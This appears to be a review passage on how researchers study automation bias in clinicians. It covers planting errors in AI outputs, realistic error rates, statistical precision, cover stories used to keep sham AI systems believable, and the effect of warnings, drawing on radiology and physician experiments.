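Researchers can change part of a real program's output, so that the errors look like the program's own. The chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes experiments in which Zheng and colleagues edited the marks on mammograms. Seven radiologists read the mammograms once without marks and under four conditions with marks, each with its own rates of missed lesions and false alarms. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas. Zheng and colleagues could vary the error rate without changing the images, which researchers who select real mistakes cannot do. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues altered a program's verdicts instead, shifting some of its categories by one step.

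Altered outputs tend to leave out cancers that are easier to find than the ones the program really misses. If researchers delete a correct mark, they create a false negative on a cancer that the program had found, and people usually find those cancers too. In the data from Alberdi's team, unaided readers caught 90% of the cancers that the program marked correctly and 46% of those it left unmarked. Deleting marks from the first group would show how readers respond when a visible cancer is left unmarked, but it would give a poor estimate of how many cancers they would miss with the real program.

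Some of the AI's outputs are already wrong before researchers change anything, and altering one of these may correct it by accident. Researchers therefore have to check every output against the ground truth, rather than count the ones they changed as errors and the rest as correct.

### Writing errors into a language model's text

Researchers can make one sentence of a language model's answer wrong and leave the rest correct and in the model's fluent style. They can choose which sentence to change and how much harm the error would do. Qazi and colleagues inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's diagnostic suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

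An inserted error may contradict the text around it. If a model's reasoning points to pneumonia and the researchers change only the final diagnosis, a careful physician can spot the contradiction. When the error is the model's own, the reasoning may support it. Researchers can rewrite the reasoning to fit an inserted error, but then the physicians are responding to an argument that a person designed to mislead them.

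Errors in text are also harder to score than errors in a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates. Some physicians edited a draft but left the error in, so counting every edit as a sign of vigilance would have overstated how many errors they caught.

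Researchers can instead wait for the model's own mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physician was right at first and the model wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of those 48. Such errors are realistic, but researchers get few of them and cannot control their content.

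### How convincing should a planted error be?

An error should be clear enough for experts to agree that it is wrong, but not so crude that readers reject it and may distrust every output that follows. Gaube and colleagues consulted six more radiologists to check that both the correct and the wrong advice were plausible. They also wrote false findings to support each false diagnosis, as a competent but mistaken colleague might.

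A larger error is not always easier to resist. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, an experiment with mammograms, the size and direction of radiologists' errors followed those of the suggestions. The radiologists were wrong 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A single figure like this can combine minor and serious errors. Researchers can have a clinician rate the possible harm of each error, as a pharmacist did in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, and report serious errors separately.

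The false finding in a wrong output can matter as much as the case it is attached to. A 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians reused the eight X-rays from the study by Gaube and colleagues and also rotated the errors. When the invented AI described a broken rib as a nodule in the lung, only 14% of physicians gave the right diagnosis, compared with 54% of those who received correct advice. When it described pneumonia as congested veins, 53% were right, compared with 95% with correct advice. Accuracy was about 40 points lower with wrong advice in both cases, but 74 points lower on a third X-ray, where the AI described a dislocated collarbone as a thickened patch on the lining of the lung. With only eight cases, replacing one or two of these false findings could noticeably change the overall result.

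That experiment was designed mainly to compare two kinds of explanation. Half the design used local explanations, boxes drawn around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. Each physician saw only one kind, and looked at the X-ray before the advice appeared.

| Advice | Right diagnosis with boxes | Right diagnosis with example images |
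|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, they made only a small difference that was not statistically significant, though there were far fewer readings with wrong advice (429) than with correct advice (1,306). Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure called "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly adopts the AI's answer. Boxes raised it for both correct and wrong advice. This is evidence that physicians accepted wrong advice faster when it had a box, but not that they accepted it more often.

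The experiment had no condition with advice alone, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better or worse than none. The explanations were also made up by three radiologists, who drew the boxes and chose the example images, including those that supported the wrong diagnoses. The AI's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so advice with low confidence was no more likely to be wrong. When a real system is wrong, its boxes may be in odd places and its confidence may drop, and either would give physicians a chance to notice the error.

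In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with explanatory marks on the image, but all the advice was correct, so the study could show only the benefit of the marks. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), explanations helped participants when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice and did harm when it didn't, for instance when a correct answer came with an inaccurate explanation. A visibly bad explanation for a wrong answer can therefore be useful, because it gives the reader a reason to reject the answer.

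How the wrong outputs are made may help to explain why studies disagree about heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a program. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps roughly halved how often radiologists followed the altered categories in the study by Pesapane and colleagues. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI advice. If researchers change the category a program assigned but keep its real heatmap, the heatmap may still fit the original answer, and readers could notice the mismatch. That mismatch would not be there if the program had made the mistake itself.

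Citations may make a wrong text answer more convincing, as boxes do for a wrong reading of an image. Chanda and colleagues examined decisions in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to think that its sources supported it. An experiment could test the effect of the sources by giving the same wrong answer to different physicians, some with a source that seems to support it and some with one that plainly doesn't.

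## How many errors should be planted, and does the rate change the result?

Planting more errors makes the estimate of automation bias more precise but the AI less believable. Each wrong output adds an answer from every reader, but it also gives the reader another chance to notice that the AI is wrong and stop trusting it. If readers have a one-in-five chance of recognising any given error, 36% of them will notice at least one of two planted errors, and 93% will notice at least one of twelve. With twelve errors, many of the later answers will therefore show how people treat a system they have already seen fail.

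### Planted error rates and real ones

Some experiments stay close to realistic error rates. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half showing lung cancer, and decide which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The sham AI was wrong on 12 of the X-rays (13%). Other experiments use higher rates. Qazi and colleagues put errors into three of six written cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of a program's suggestions on 200 mammograms and acknowledged that this was far above the error rate of a deployed system.

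The table compares these rates with those of real systems. The chest X-ray figures come from a review of 503 studies that Bernstein and colleagues cite. The screening mammography figures come from *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of 447,676 examinations. A dash means the source gives no figure, or the outputs don't divide neatly into misses and false alarms.

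| Study or system | All wrong outputs | Diseased cases missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment: Bernstein and colleagues | 13% (12 of 90) | 9% | 18% |
| Experiment: Dratsch and colleagues | 30% (12 of 40) | – | – |
| Experiment: Pesapane and colleagues | 30% (60 of 200) | – | – |
| Experiment: Taib and colleagues | 47% (28 of 60) | 35% | 70% |
| Experiment: Qazi and colleagues | 50% (3 of 6) | – | – |
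| Real: bleeding in the skull on emergency CT | about 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Real: chest X-ray programs | 12% if half the patients have disease | 13% | 11% |
| Real: screening mammography, strict cut-off | about 11% | – | about 11% |
| Real: Epic Sepsis Model | about 20% | 67% | 17% |

The error rate of a real system depends on where its users set the cut-off. The mammography review pooled results for Transpara, a commercial program that scores examinations from 1 to 10. With a cut-off of 9, false positives made up 10.8% of results and false negatives 0.12%. With a cut-off of 3, false positives rose to 71.8% and false negatives fell to 0.02%. In the British mammography trial, nearly one examination in four was a cancer that the program had missed. That is almost 200 times Transpara's rate at a cut-off of 9, mostly because two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer.

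High error rates also occur outside experiments, however. The Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez recounts that researchers then found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A planted error rate that would be unrealistic for a good mammography program may therefore be realistic for a poor warning system.

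### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Dratsch and colleagues tried to get both precision and believability by first building readers' trust in the AI. Their 27 radiologists rated ten mammograms with correct BI-RADS suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the software looked like a working product, with an analysis screen and a heatmap that readers could switch on and off.

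| Readers | Average experience with mammography | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The typical inexperienced reader correctly rated two or three of the 12 mammograms shown with a wrong suggestion, and the typical very experienced reader five or six. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards the suggestion, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

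Readers' accuracy was about 80% when the AI suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. This difference is often described as a fall in accuracy, but the experiment had no unaided reads to measure a fall from, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 60-point gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Readers erred on about 80% of reads with wrong suggestions, but they may have followed the suggestion less often than that, because the 80% includes any reads where they rejected it and chose a different wrong category.

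The ten correct suggestions at the start probably raised the number of errors that readers accepted. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the next 40 mammograms, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. A radiologist who recognised that all ten were correct therefore had good reason to expect much better than 70% accuracy on the rest. The inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two.

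But a run of correct suggestions can build trust in this way only if readers can tell that the suggestions are correct. Somebody with five months' experience of mammography often can't. These readers may have trusted the AI because they believed it was a new product, or because they doubted their own ability, and they might have followed just as many wrong suggestions without the first ten mammograms. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every reader began with the same ten. Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning some readers a first block that contains errors.

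A long run of correct outputs is realistic, since a program with a 5% error rate produces an average of 19 correct outputs between errors. The rest of the experiment was unrealistic because readers met an error after every two or three correct suggestions. If they grew suspicious, their average over all 12 errors would understate how readily they followed the first. RSNA's figures offer a little evidence that they did not, because reading times kept falling during the experiment and suspicious readers might have slowed down. But growing familiarity with the software could also have shortened the readings.

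### How precise is a following rate?

The number of planted errors matters less for precision than it seems to, because answers from the same reader are alike. Some readers trust AI and follow most of its mistakes, while others follow hardly any. Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-reader correlation, which is 0 if knowing one of a reader's answers is no help in predicting the next, and 1 if all of a reader's answers are the same. For a following rate *p*, measured with *R* readers who each see *m* errors, and a within-reader correlation *r*, the approximate 95% margin is:

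margin = 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*R* × *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) ]

A study with six readers and 12 errors each would produce 72 answers. At a following rate of 33%, the margin would be about 11 points if the answers were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the last bracket is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Multiplying the margin by the square root of 2.1 raises it to about 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 49%. Even this is optimistic, because 1.96 assumes a large number of readers. With six, a multiplier of about 2.57 is safer, and the margin grows to 21 points.

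Researchers who want a narrower interval can add errors or readers:

| Design | Answers to wrong outputs | Margin (using 1.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 readers, 12 errors each | 72 | ±16 points |
| 6 readers, 24 errors each | 144 | ±14 points |
| 12 readers, 12 errors each | 144 | ±11 points |
| 36 readers, 2 errors each | 72 | ±11 points |

If six readers each judge 12 errors, doubling either the errors or the readers gives 144 answers, but doubling the readers narrows the margin of error much more. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same reader, 12 answers from one reader carry about as much information as 5.7 independent answers, and 24 carry only as much as 7.3. Even with an unlimited number of errors, six readers would leave a margin of about 12 points, because adding errors doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling so few readers.

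The design in the last row of the table also eases the conflict between precision and believability. Thirty-six readers who see two errors each give a narrower margin than six who see 12 each, even though the number of answers is the same. If each reader judges 40 cases, the AI's error rate is 5% instead of 30%. However, the larger group has to make 1,440 readings instead of 240, and radiologists' time is expensive.

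The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The spread of scores on wrong suggestions among the 27 readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues implies a value nearer 0.04, which would reduce the margin for six readers and 12 errors to about 13 points. Adding readers would still reduce the margin more than adding errors.

The formula ignores differences between the errors. The experiments with altered X-ray diagnoses showed that one false finding can mislead far more physicians than another. If different readers' answers to the same error also have a correlation of 0.1, a study with 12 errors will have a margin of error of at least 8 points, however many readers it recruits. Researchers can avoid this limit by planting different errors for different readers, so that the study covers many errors while each reader sees only a few.

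Published intervals can be narrower than the simple formula allows. Bernstein and colleagues analysed the answers of five radiologists, and only four of the 12 planted errors were cancers that the sham AI called normal. In one condition the radiologists missed 33.0% of these cancers, with a 95% interval of 21.5% to 46.9% from a statistical model. Even if all 20 answers (five readers times four cancers) were independent, the simple formula would give an interval of about 12% to 54%, so the model's interval probably understates the uncertainty.

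Planting more errors per reader does not guarantee a precise estimate either. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, six radiologists followed 65 of 180 altered suggestions (36.1%) that appeared before they had made a decision. The margin of error is 7 percentage points if all the answers are independent, but 14 if answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.1.

### Do readers follow a less accurate AI less often?

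If clinicians adjust their trust to an AI's accuracy, a study that plants too many errors will underestimate how often they follow the rare errors of a good system. Comparing existing studies does little to show whether this happens. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, where 13% of outputs were wrong, wrong "normal" outputs raised the share of cancers missed from 2.7% to 33.0%. In the trial by Taib and colleagues, where 47% of outputs were wrong, they raised it from 29% to 61%. The increases are almost the same, at 30 and 32 percentage points, but the images, the readers and the difficulty of the cancers all differed.

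Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, made the comparison within one experiment. Twenty chest radiologists and ten trainees first read 120 chest X-rays without AI, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then split the readers into two groups of equal skill, and each group reread the X-rays with a different AI program. Both programs were real, but one was trained on a full set of images and the other on only a tenth of it. The readers did not know there were two programs.

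Readers with the more accurate program changed their answer to match the AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%), compared with 229 of 386 (59%) for readers with the less accurate one. The first group also got better at telling cancer cases from healthy ones, with the area under the curve rising from 0.77 to 0.82, while the second group stayed at 0.75. Chang Min Park, who led the research, attributed the difference in how often readers followed the AI to trust. He said in RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) that people are more susceptible to AI when its diagnostic performance is high.

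The 67% and 59% don't establish that, because they combine good and bad changes. A radiologist who sees a missed tumour once the AI points to it changes the answer because the tumour is there. Suppose readers accept 75% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, whichever program they use. If the better program is right in 77% of its disagreements with them and the weaker one in 54%, they will follow the first 67% of the time and the second 59%. The whole difference would then come from the quality of the advice, with no change in trust.

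The two programs also tended to make errors on X-rays of different difficulty. RSNA gives their accuracy at each level of difficulty, which works out to about 14 errors for the better program and 28 for the weaker. Eleven of the 14 were on the hardest X-rays, while more than half of the 28 were on easier ones, where a reader has a better chance of spotting them. Even if the researchers had separately reported how often readers followed wrong suggestions, a lower rate for the weaker program could have reflected errors that were easier to spot rather than lower trust.

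Chance is a further possibility. With a within-reader correlation of 0.1, the eight-point difference has an interval running from about −5 to +20 points.

The small size of the difference is perhaps more informative. The weaker program made twice as many errors, yet readers followed it in most of the cases counted. One radiologist with 17 years' experience correctly marked a three-centimetre tumour when working alone, then changed the answer to normal because the weaker program had found nothing. The readers may have had little sign that anything was wrong. The 334 and 386 cases appear to be those in which the AI disagreed with the reader's first answer. If so, each reader met about 22 disagreements with the better program and 26 with the weaker. A radiologist who doesn't know the true diagnoses can judge a program only by its disagreements, and four more in 120 X-rays are easy to overlook.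 Morton (2023), in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, adds that neither experience with AI nor attitudes towards it significantly affected how well the readers did with its help.

Comparing two models with very different accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the error rate, because the more accurate model may also give more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with language models. GPT-5 was given clinical information and descriptions written by radiologists, and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o was given the same clinical information but the images instead of the descriptions, and was right 27% of the time. The odds that readers accepted a wrong suggestion were 1.71 times as high when the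 model gave a higher-quality rationale for it. In one case, four out of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis that came with a persuasive argument.

To test the effect of the error rate directly, researchers could plant the same two errors for every reader, then randomly assign readers to see no other errors, a few, or many. Any difference in how often readers followed the two shared errors would be an effect of the rate. The mammography experiments by Zheng and colleagues came close to this design. Radiologists missed more unmarked cancers when the marks were less accurate, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a worse program simply made people more careful.

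### The first failure and the ones after it

An average over all the planted errors can hide a change in behaviour partway through. If readers follow 60% of the first three errors, notice that something is wrong, and follow only 24% of the next nine, their overall following rate is 33%. The 60% is more useful to a hospital whose AI rarely fails, because its clinicians will usually meet an error after a long run of good results. Researchers can look for such a change by randomising the order of cases and reporting separately how often readers followed the first error, although a study with six readers would have only six first errors to count.

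Readers may learn more easily from errors that share a pattern than from scattered ones. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had people classify 60 artificial tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. The AI was wrong on ten samples, all with 40% dark and 60% light cells, so its error rate was 17% overall but 100% on that kind of sample. A participant who spotted the pattern could have ignored the AI on those samples and safely followed it on the rest. Ten errors scattered at random would give the same overall rate but no pattern to spot.

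How steadily an automated system performs, as well as how well, can affect how many of its errors people catch. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered, managed fuel and watched an automated monitor that was supposed to catch engine faults. They noticed far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all of its failures either way. The researchers called the lapse complacency. In her editorial on the British mammography trial, which Hall quotes, Paola Clauser similarly warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

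Reader studies rarely tell clinicians what happened to the patients, so they leave open whether clinicians would stop trusting a bad system if they saw the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

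In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
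|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

After seeing all 60 outcomes, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Those who rated it more reliable did not follow the labels significantly more than the others.

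In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped make the labels look right. They gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" ones. Because the drug worked, about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second, so someone keeping a rough count of recoveries would have seen the AI's prediction come true. The flaw showed only when comparing treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. Even then, there were too few patients to rule out a moderate difference.

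The second experiment is harder to explain away because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians' choices therefore could not create a false difference between the groups, yet they still rated the drug about 20 points more effective in the patients with the favourable label. They also believed that the useless drug worked, as people often do when most patients recover anyway, but that belief alone would have raised both ratings equally.

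Vinas and colleagues point out that the physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that somebody had already validated the AI, in which case deferring to it was not unreasonable. The error rate was the same for all participants, so the experiments don't measure how trust changes with it. They suggest that clinicians can work with a worthless system for 60 cases, see the outcome of each one, and still trust it. Planting many errors may therefore damage the AI's credibility less than the number of noticed errors would imply, at least when no single case reveals the error. On a mammogram, by contrast, a radiologist can sometimes see that there is nothing under a wrong mark.

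## What are readers told, and how is the deception kept?

A radiologist who knows that 12 of 90 AI outputs are wrong on purpose will go looking for the 12. Researchers therefore keep some facts to themselves. They can hide:

- that they have planted errors
- how many errors they have planted
- how many of the patients have the disease
- that the AI does not exist
- that they are studying the reader's behaviour rather than the AI.

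Researchers can hide the errors, their number and the share of patients with disease by not mentioning them, but they usually have to say something untrue to pass off a sham AI as real or disguise a study's purpose. The share of patients with disease matters because people search differently when they expect to find little. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that observers miss far more targets when targets are rare.

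Researchers need to tell fewer lies when they use a real program's genuine mistakes. The radiologists in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used commercial software, and the researchers didn't tell them how the study worked or what mix of cases it contained. But the true information they were given could still mislead them. Before the first session, the researchers showed them five sample scans, all correctly marked, to build trust in the program. Half of the 20 test scans then had at least one false mark. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial program must be tuned to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might have missed.

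### A cover story kept up for four sessions

Bernstein and colleagues had to invent more, because their AI did not exist. Six radiologists with one to 14 years' experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, almost four months apart on average, and said each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked unaided in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each X-ray. Michael Atalay, a thoracic radiologist on the research team, chose each word. He gave a wrong "Abnormal" to eight of the 45 healthy patients and a wrong "Normal" to four of the 45 with lung cancer.

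| What the radiologists heard | What was true |
|---|---|
| The study looks at several AI programs, a different one in each session | All three AI sessions used the same invented outputs |
| Each program has an area under the curve above 0.85 | The invented outputs came to 0.87 |
| The patients are all smokers aged 55 to 75, so the set contains more disease than usual | Half had lung cancer, and about a quarter were 77 or older |
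| The team will compare each radiologist's performance with the others' | The team made no such comparison, and said this only to encourage effort |

The researchers also varied what they told the radiologists about the AI's results. They said in one session that the results would be saved and in another that they would be deleted, and the order of these two sessions was random. In the last session, they again said the results would be saved, and a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal.

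| Session | Cancers missed after a wrong "Normal" | False alarms after a wrong "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The excess error rate was 18 to 30 percentage points for missed cancers and 29 to 35 points for false alarms. All the increases were statistically significant except the rise in false alarms in the session with boxes, which fell just short (p = 0.052).

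Working alone, the radiologists already ordered scans for half of these eight healthy patients. The X-rays may have looked suspicious, but the cover story could also have contributed. The radiologists believed that every patient was an ageing smoker and that the set contained more disease than usual, and nobody would undergo the scans they ordered.

False alarms were less common when the radiologists thought the AI's results would be deleted (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.03). Misses were also less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grayson Baird, a member of the team, suggested in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* that radiologists fear liability, because one wrong decision to overrule the AI stays in the patient's file however often they are right to overrule it. Similarly, two radiologists in the aneurysm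 study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI even if they doubted it. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, and the drop in false alarms amounts to about two answers out of 40.

The effect of the box is harder to explain, because misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) on four cancers that never had a box. The AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The difference is also only two or three answers out of 20.

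One weakness of the cover story was that the three supposedly different programs gave identical answers on all 90 X-rays, including the same 12 mistakes. A radiologist who remembered an X-ray might have become suspicious or taken the repeated answer as a second opinion, but the long gaps between sessions made both unlikely.

One radiologist did not fully believe the story, correctly suspected that the experimenter might be interested in the readers' behaviour, and had not noticed the instructions about saving and deleting results. The team left this reader out of the analysis, so all the percentages above come from the other five. The deception also took place among colleagues, which may have made it harder to keep up. The six readers' initials, given in the paper, match those of six of its co-authors.

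Excluding suspicious readers makes sense, because someone who expects a trick may check the AI more carefully than usual. But a reader who distrusts the AI in an experiment may also distrust it in a hospital, so excluding such people could inflate the measured bias. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the exclusion rule before they see the results, and by reporting the figures with and without the suspicious readers. If researchers check for suspicion by asking "Did you suspect that the AI was fake?", some people will say yes with hindsight. An open question about what the study was for gives less away.

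### Blinding the experimenter and the scorers

An experimenter who knows which AI results are wrong can spoil a seeded-error study by revealing this to the readers. Bernstein ran the sessions by video call, read each AI result aloud and wrote down the radiologists' spoken answers. He was blinded to which patients had cancer, because a pause or a change of tone could have warned the radiologists that a result was wrong. He did know whether he was telling them that the results would be saved or deleted, because he repeated this as he read them out. His blinding therefore protected the comparison between right and wrong results better than the comparison between saved and deleted ones. Online experiments avoid this problem because no experimenter is present.

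Scorers need blinding when they have to use judgement. A yes-or-no answer about a CT scan is right or wrong whoever marks it, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues needed more complex scoring. Under its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors would earn points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. A reviewer who knew that a doctor had received flawed advice might mark a borderline answer more harshly, so the plan called for blinded reviewers. This blinding is imperfect because an answer that repeats a planted error suggests which group the doctor was in.

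Registering a study in advance can give the deception away. Akhtar and colleagues entered the number of flawed cases in a separate registry field for details to be hidden. But the public description, published three weeks before the planned start, said that some recommendations would be deliberately flawed. A doctor who looked up the trial could have learned that there were planted errors, though not how many.

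### Does the AI have to seem real?

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* explicitly told 92 radiologists that a real AI would support them, to avoid suspicion. It also kept the errors believable. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, but only two of them by more than one step on the BI-RADS scale.

Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, found that wrong diagnoses attributed to an AI could mislead doctors who knew the exercise was a simulation with no real AI. Fifty British general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions from photographs and short patient histories, before and after seeing the supposed AI's diagnosis. They didn't know that two of the ten diagnoses they were shown were wrong, one calling a cancer benign and the other calling a benign lesion cancer. On these two lesions, correct diagnoses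 fell from 46% to 22% after the doctors saw the wrong diagnoses, and correct decisions about what to do next fell from 54% to 25%.

Doctors who deferred to the invented AI may have been trusting the researchers as much as any machine. Somebody must have written the diagnoses, and a doctor in a medical study might reasonably assume that the researchers know the right answers. To find out how much belief in the AI adds, researchers could show every doctor the same outputs and tell only half the doctors that the AI is invented.

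### Do warnings protect readers?

In many studies, researchers tell readers that the AI can be wrong but not that they planted errors. This warning is honest and close to what clinicians hear about real products, but it could also change the result.

Three experiments at the University of Warwick, published in 2023, tested warnings about computer-aided detection, the older name for software that marks suspicious areas. Each experiment had 40 participants from the university's volunteer pool, none trained in reading mammograms. Their average age in each experiment was between 18 and 24. After a short lesson, they searched for tumours that the researchers had pasted onto normal mammograms. Red boxes marked some of the tumours and some harmless areas.

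In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made similar numbers of errors.

The second experiment used much stronger language. One group was told that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them, and the other was told that the boxes were accurate and to use them. When a box was in the wrong place, the group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03). When the box was right, they did not miss significantly more cancers. In the third experiment, only 10% of the mammograms had a tumour, instead of 50%. The strong warning again reduced false alarms when the box was wrong, but it no longer reduced misses, which are the more dangerous error in screening.

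These results are weaker evidence about warnings than they seem. Every participant read a message either encouraging or discouraging use of the boxes, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both messages. The strong message also ordered participants not to use the software, an instruction no hospital would give about a product it had just bought. The boxes also deserved little trust, since 45 of the 105 in the second experiment and 245 of the 305 in the third were wrong. Even so, wrong boxes misled people who had been instructed to ignore them.

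Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, included people who received no warning. Participants without medical training did the tissue-sorting task from the pair's earlier study, in which the AI is always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, 175 students saw one of three introductions:

| What students read about the AI's recommendations | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong |
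|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% |
| 80% are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The first two statements contain the same information, and the groups given them did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The data therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. The only significant difference was between the students told about the 20% and those told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

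A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had mixed results. In the second experiment, people who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, while people who did not read it made errors on about 30%. In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference, with error rates of 32% and 35%. People who worked without the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples.

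The evidence from clinicians is also discouraging. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students made many errors despite a warning that the alerts were occasionally wrong. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of radiologists who watched no video. However, the 92 radiologists were divided into seven groups of about 13, which may have been too small to reveal a moderate effect.

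A general warning doesn't tell the reader which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of cues meant to supply this information. Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for every case, a traffic light and a score that summarised how three other language models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic lights, because the same physicians also saw the general accuracy figure.

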